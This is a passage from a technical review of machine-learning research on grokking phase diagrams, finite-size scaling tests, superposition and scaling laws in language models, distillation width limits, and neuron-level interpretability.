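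The cutoff could account for part of this boundary. In Kataria's fit, the time to generalise is proportional to *λ*^−0.64, so reducing weight decay tenfold makes it about 4.4 times longer. A run that needs 40,000 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 would need about 175,000 at 0.1, and would count as a failure. Many runs at 0.1 did generalise, which is also evidence against a strict barrier. The same fit supports Liu and colleagues on the role of data, since doubling the training fraction cut the time to generalise to about a quarter.

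### One run, two labels

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* uses another rule for labelling runs. A run has generalised if its final training and validation accuracies are both at least 95%. A run that has generalised counts as grokking if validation accuracy was still below 50% when training accuracy first reached 95%, and as comprehension otherwise. This rule measures how far validation accuracy lags behind training accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues measure how many steps it takes to catch up.

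The two rules can label the same run differently. Suppose training accuracy passes 90% at step 2,000 and 95% at step 2,100, when validation accuracy is 30%. Validation accuracy then passes 90% at step 2,700 and finishes at 99%. This is comprehension under Liu and colleagues' rule because the two accuracies pass 90% only 700 steps apart, but it is grokking under the newer rule because validation accuracy was only 30% when training accuracy passed 95%. If validation accuracy had been 60% at step 2,100 but had not passed 90% until step 8,000, the labels would be reversed.

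### Changing the data

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* also describes two experiments on how the data affect grokking. The first used a two-layer transformer and addition modulo 97, counting (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) as separate examples. Trained on a random half of the 9,409 examples, the network grokked. The experimenters then split the examples so that (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) were always on the same side of the split, and left everything else unchanged. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions, each with a new seed and a new split.

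The two training sets were the same size, but the second contained less information. Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, seeing either order gives the answer to both. A random half includes at least one order of about 75% of the pairs, while the symmetrical split includes only 50%. Grokking returned when the experimenters separated enough mirror pairs to raise this coverage to between about 65% and 70%. With ordinary random splits, grokking appeared over nearly the same range of coverage as they enlarged the training set.

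The experiment therefore supports the idea of a critical amount of data, if we count distinct facts rather than examples. Liu and colleagues' toy model already counted this way, treating the two orders as one pair. The grokking run also used no weight decay, so the mechanism proposed by Pracher and colleagues cannot explain every case of delayed generalisation.

In the second experiment, the task was to calculate *xʸ* modulo 1997. The experimenters drew a diagram over learning rate and weight decay for each of several datasets. The smallest used values of *x* and *y* below 97, and the largest used values below 1,997. As the dataset grew, memorisation cells became fewer and then vanished, while comprehension cells appeared. Confusion was also common in the larger datasets. None of these diagrams contained grokking cells, but when the experimenters made the task easier by reducing the modulus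 to 997, grokking appeared at intermediate dataset sizes.

They explain both experiments with low-loss regions. A dataset's low-loss region is the set of weight settings whose loss on that dataset is below some threshold. A network that generalises is in the overlap between the training and validation regions, and one that has only memorised is in the training region outside the overlap. In grokking, the network first reaches the training region and later drifts into the overlap. This drift is possible because the loss can keep falling after every training answer is correct. In their example, it fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002.

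Adding data shrinks the regions, because each example further constrains the weights. The part outside the overlap should shrink fastest, since a lookup table has to store every new answer while the rule stays the same. With the largest dataset, the network would have to memorise about two million answers with fewer than a million weights. On this view, grokking is a sign that there is too little training data for the size of the network. Better settings can shorten the delay, as Liu and colleagues found, but once the two regions coincide, no settings can produce grokking.

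Nobody can measure these regions directly, because they lie in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The diagrams only show where particular training runs ended up, and those runs differed in how much training they included. The network passed through the smallest dataset 150,000 times and the largest 2,000 times. With the batch sizes used, the number of updates fell from 150,000 to about 62,000, so some of the confusion with large datasets may reflect insufficient training.

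A second test has a similar problem. The experimenters trained networks to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss, which should be hard if the regions coincide. This became harder as the dataset grew, but at the largest size the networks failed on the training data too. The experimenters acknowledge that this may only show that the networks had become hard to train.

### How often a network groks

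All these diagrams give each cell a single label, but runs with identical settings can end differently. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often a transformer with 11,856 weights learned addition modulo 10, using ten or more seeds per setting. The success rate was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. A diagram of these four settings with one seed each would show the more common outcome in every cell only about half the time.

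Even the seed does not fully determine the result. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but used four processor threads instead of one, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding errors. The outcome changed in 49 runs, but the total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes, while the total went from 86 to 85.

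Ootani had earlier seen apparently large effects of thread count and graphics processors, but neither appeared in the paired comparisons. The network had also seemed unable to learn a harder task with four inputs. It failed with all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the examples, but succeeded with all five seeds when trained on 40%.

Ootani defines grokking more loosely than the others. A run counts if its best validation accuracy reaches 70%, with no minimum delay, and in these runs validation accuracy followed training accuracy fairly closely. The percentages therefore show how often the network generalised, and many of the successes might count as comprehension under Liu and colleagues' rule. Ootani leaves open whether rounding errors matter as much in larger networks, where their effects may average out.

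## Do the regimes hold in larger systems and in language models?

Physicists test for phase transitions with finite-size scaling, which requires a system that can be enlarged. In grokking, it is not obvious what to enlarge. A wider or deeper network is a different model, so *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* enlarges the task instead. It treats the modulus *p* as the system size and uses the same two-layer transformer, with a width of 128, throughout.

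The control parameter is the training fraction *f*. The experimenters measured the variance in the network's internal representations of unseen examples. The order parameter is the natural logarithm of the variance along the five strongest directions divided by the variance along all the others. It is 0 if the five directions hold half the variance and about 4.6 if they hold 99%. Networks that have learned modular addition represent the integers with a few regular wave patterns, so the order parameter should rise when a network generalises.

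The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. As *p* grew, the order parameter rose over a narrower range of *f*.

### Where the curves cross

A steeper curve alone does not show that all the sizes share one boundary. Physicists check this with the Binder cumulant, *U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩/(3⟨*m*²⟩²), where *m* is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean an average over many measurements. In a cold magnet, *m* is close to one of two opposite values, and *U* is near 2/3. In a hot magnet, *m* scatters around zero in a bell curve, and *U* is near 0. Enlarging the magnet pushes *U* closer to 2/3 on the cold side and closer to 0 on the hot side. If there is a phase transition between them, the curves of *U* against temperature for different sizes therefore cross at nearly the same temperature, whereas in a smooth crossover they have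 no common crossing point.

The experimenters averaged over the 50 seeds for the networks. The order parameter does not scatter around zero, so the values 2/3 and 0 do not have their usual meaning, but a shared crossing is still informative. The curves crossed near *f* = 0.390, with no significant drift as *p* grew. A finer sweep over six primes from 149 to 397 and fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 put the crossing at 0.418 and narrowed the spread between crossings from 0.057 to 0.019. Subtraction and multiplication also had shared crossings, at somewhat higher fractions than addition.

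A random 41.8% of the ordered pairs includes about 66% of the unordered pairs in at least one order. That coverage is within the range where grokking returned in the mirror-pair experiment on addition modulo 97, although that network trained without weight decay.

The experimenters then measured how much the order parameter varied between seeds. The peak of this variation keeps growing with system size at a genuine transition but levels off in a crossover. They fitted the peaks with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a simple curve that levels off. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rises with both the error and the number of adjustable constants. The power law fitted better, with an AIC lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. If the first comparison used one peak per prime, a difference of 11.4 means that the levelling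 curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's.

This is good evidence against that particular curve. But the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, and a peak that levelled off only at larger primes would look much the same over this range. The width was also fixed at 128, which may be too small for a large enough *p*, and the bottleneck would then change. The number of passes through the training data also varied with *p*. At *f* = 0.4, the training set grows from about 1,100 pairs to 63,000 while the limit stays at 40,000 steps, so the largest task gets at most about 325 passes, compared with about 18,000 for the smallest.

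### Does the order parameter jump?

Rubin and colleagues had predicted a first-order transition in two-layer networks. In one of their models, a teacher computes each answer from the input's position along one direction, and the order parameter Φ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. With little data, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. The transition depends on *u* = *n*²*σₐ*²/(*σ*⁴*dN*), where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs, *N* the number of neurons, *σ*² the noise and *σₐ*² the scale of the output weights, so *u* quadruples when the data doubles and halves when the width doubles. In their example, new minima appear at *u* ≈ 30.2, close to Φ = 1 and Φ = −1. No minimum moves gradually to the teacher's direction, so a neuron has to jump there.

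Beyond the threshold, some neurons jump into alignment with the teacher while others stay near zero, because each jump reduces the remaining error that drives the others to jump. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapour under compression, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure on the remaining vapour. With still more data, all the neurons align.

This theory assumes a very large network, trained with added noise until it reaches equilibrium. It also replaces the training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking. It therefore explains why a network suddenly learns a feature as the amount of training data grows, but not why a training run generalises late. In simulations with finite datasets, Rubin and colleagues found the same changes in the neurons along with a gap between training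 and test accuracy.

The experiments on modular addition neither confirm nor rule out a jump. In the first sweep, the lowest value of *U* tended towards zero as *p* grew, which suggests a continuous transition. In the finer sweep, it became negative for the two largest primes, which can happen in a first-order transition. A negative value means that a minority of seeds lies far from the rest. For example, if the order parameter is 1 for a fraction *r* of seeds and 0 for the others, then *U* is 1 − 1/(3*r*). This is negative when *r* is below a third. But the experimenters did not find two separate groups of seeds.

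That absence may be only weak evidence against the theory of Rubin and colleagues, in which the two states coexist among the neurons of a single network. If every seed had a similar mixture, the distribution across seeds would have one peak. Measuring the overlaps of individual neurons would test the theory more directly.

### Axes that nobody can set

The grokking diagrams vary settings such as learning rate and weight decay, which developers also choose when they train a language model. The superposition diagram is harder to apply to language models. The number, density and importance of a language model's features depend on the text and on what the model has learned from it, and nobody has a list of the true features.

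Researchers often estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. The number of features it finds depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the experimenter chooses. Tests of superposition in language models have therefore been indirect. They check whether trained models match a prediction from the toy model, usually about how loss depends on width.

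### Loss and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave the toy model features of unequal frequency, with the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature proportional to 1/*i*^*α*. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay left out most of the rare features, while a negative version, which pulls each feature's vector towards length 1, kept all of them.

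Varying weight decay and *α* together gave three kinds of behaviour. With weak superposition, the loss is mostly the total frequency of the features the network doesn't store. When it stores only the *m* most common ones, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(*α*−1), so at *α* = 1.5 doubling the width cuts the loss by about 29%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between vectors. The average squared overlap of many vectors spread around *m* dimensions is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss, whatever the exact frequencies, unless *α* exceeds about 1.5. Above that, the loss falls faster.

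To apply this to language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. Token frequencies follow a power law with *α* close to 1, so the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*. They fitted the loss of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*k*, and found *k* = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, another family of language models, they inferred *k* = 0.88 ± 0.06. The overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens also fell roughly as 1/*m*.

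The overlaps are weak evidence by themselves, because random vectors have the same average overlap. It is also unsurprising that tokens share dimensions, since the models have more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Tokens may be a poor stand-in for the more abstract features inside a model.

The exponent is better evidence, but it has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and the fit attributes the whole improvement to width. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that in a well-proportioned model the loss due to limited depth should shrink at a similar rate, but they do not know the formula for that loss. Other theories also predict 1/*m*. In one, many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, which average out as the network grows.

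In the toy model, Guo and colleagues found the 1/*m* law only well above the critical width, so language models that follow it would be in the full-representation phase. Researchers would still need to see the scaling change at some width to show that the phase boundary exists in language models.

### A critical width for small students

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) looks for such a boundary in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger teacher. Students tend to stop improving before they match the teacher. Sarkar and Deka propose that a narrow student has no room for all of the teacher's features and drops the least important ones. By their formula, a student needs a width of *Fq* ln(1/*q*) to hold *F* features of density *q*. This is the same expression as Guo and colleagues' Ē log(*n*/Ē), where *n* is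 the number of features and Ē is *nq*. But Guo and colleagues derive it only up to a constant factor, which Sarkar and Deka take to be 1.

Their teacher was Pythia-410M, an open language model with a width of 1,024. In a middle layer, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 dictionary entries used 28,665 of them, about 218 at a time. These numbers give a critical width of 1,065, and those from two other layers give 1,147 and 1,186. These estimates are uncertain because the number of entries used is close to the size of the dictionary, and the experiment used only one dictionary size. The formula therefore doesn't establish whether the teacher's width is above or below the critical width.

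They then trained five students with the teacher's depth and different widths:

| Width | Parameters | Remaining loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 |

The loss measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its remaining loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training, which lasted 30,000 steps. Sarkar and Deka call this loss an "architectural baseline" and assume it is the same for every student. With this baseline and one scaling factor, their formula fits the other losses well (*R*² = 0.993). However, a smooth power law in width, which contains no critical width, fits slightly better (0.998), though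 it has one more adjustable constant.

The loss from dropped features is predicted to disappear above the critical width, but the experiment could not show this because no student was wider than 1,065. The narrower students also had far fewer parameters, which could explain their higher loss even if they had enough room for the features. Comparing students with the same number of parameters but different widths would help separate the two explanations.

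Sarkar and Deka also tested the formula on 48 versions of the toy model, whose true features they knew. The predicted and measured losses were strongly correlated (0.93), but the formula overestimated the losses. The paper's abstract gives the formula's accuracy as above 93%, while the results section lists 93.9% as the average percentage error.

Simple classifiers could recognise six kinds of content, including French and legal text, about as well from the narrowest student's internal activity as from the teacher's, although by the formula this student had lost 88% of the features. Sarkar and Deka infer that the missing features are fine-grained, but they did not check which features had disappeared.

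### If neurons are clean, is there still superposition?

Much of the interest in superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain this, since a network with too few neurons might spread each feature over several of them and give each neuron several features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this explanation was wrong. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. These shares depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

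Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. With changes to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars rather than particular types of car. The toy models could hardly have shown this response to limited space, because their features are independent and none are natural candidates for merging.

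In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic), Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

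Other work supports the view that neurons are useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

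These findings weaken the case that superposition mixes unrelated features within neurons. They bear much less on the toy model's hidden layer, which has no neurons in this sense. Its closest counterpart in a language model is the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, but its stream has only 4,096 dimensions. If many of these neurons have distinct meanings, their vectors must overlap in the stream. So clean neurons are compatible with superposition in the stream, and may even require it, provided that later layers can still distinguish the meanings.

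The share of neurons a model needs for each token might also be a rough measure of feature density. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. In the toy model's terms, density falls with size while the number of active features grows. The toy diagrams usually vary one of these and fix the total number of features, but all three change together as language models get larger. The figures also depend on the permitted rise in loss, and a neuron is not necessarily a feature.

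### A diagram drawn from internal measurements

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* avoids the problem of counting features by using quantities that anyone can measure in an existing model. The researchers ran 96 long documents through each model and recorded the internal vector for every token at each layer. They plotted two quantities:

- **Document distinguishability**, *u* = |*δ*|²/√(tr *C*²). Here *δ* is the difference between a document's average vector and the average for the other documents, and *C* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary within the document. A high *u* makes it easier to tell which document a token came from.
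- **Document dimension**, *d_C* = (tr *C*)²/tr *C*². This counts the directions in which the vectors vary within a document, in the same way that *R* counts represented features in the toy model.

They measured eight trained models from five families and 156 untrained models with random weights in their layers. The trained models all settled near *u* = 1.08 and *d_C* = 117, typically entering the surrounding region, which the researchers call the "working phase", about a tenth of the way through their layers. Of the untrained models, 58 moved towards collapse, where vectors within a document differ very little compared with vectors from different documents. Another 90 moved towards noise, where documents become hard to tell apart. The remaining eight ended up in the working phase.

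The regions are partly built into the method. The researchers labelled every point from the later layers as trained or untrained, then assigned each position on the map to whichever group was more common among the nearest 2,000 points, after weighting the groups equally. Trained models were therefore bound to fall mostly in the region named after them, unless the two groups overlapped heavily. But the method did not force trained models of different designs to lie so close together. Their typical distance from the group's centre was a factor of about 1.2, compared with factors of 1.9 to 24 in groups of untrained models. The researchers also predicted the labels for each architecture from the other seven, but they used this check to choose the number of neighbours, so it was not an independent test of the map.

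Pythia-1.4B provides a more independent test, because the researchers did not use it to draw the regions. Across 19 snapshots from its training, the share of its later-layer points in the working phase rose from almost none at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512. No snapshots were saved between those steps, so the change could have been gradual. The researchers also tested only one model size, which is not enough to establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

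In the snapshot from before training, 89% of the later-layer points were already in the map's working phase. The researchers still assign it to the untrained phase because its path moved steadily in one direction from layer to layer. They therefore also measure how much of each layer's movement carries over to the next. This carry-over was about 0.29 in the untrained models and almost zero in the trained ones. In Pythia, it fell to near zero between the same two snapshots, at steps 256 and 512. Carry-over distinguishes the two groups where position alone does not, although the researchers still used the known labels to define the groups.

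A model's position on the map predicts little about what it can do. In five trained models, a combination of the two coordinates tracked how well a classifier could identify a token's document from the token's internal vector, but the researchers did not relate position to the quality of the models' answers. Models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters settle in nearly the same place. Pythia-1.4B entered the working phase by step 512 of 143,000, so more than 99% of its training was in that phase.
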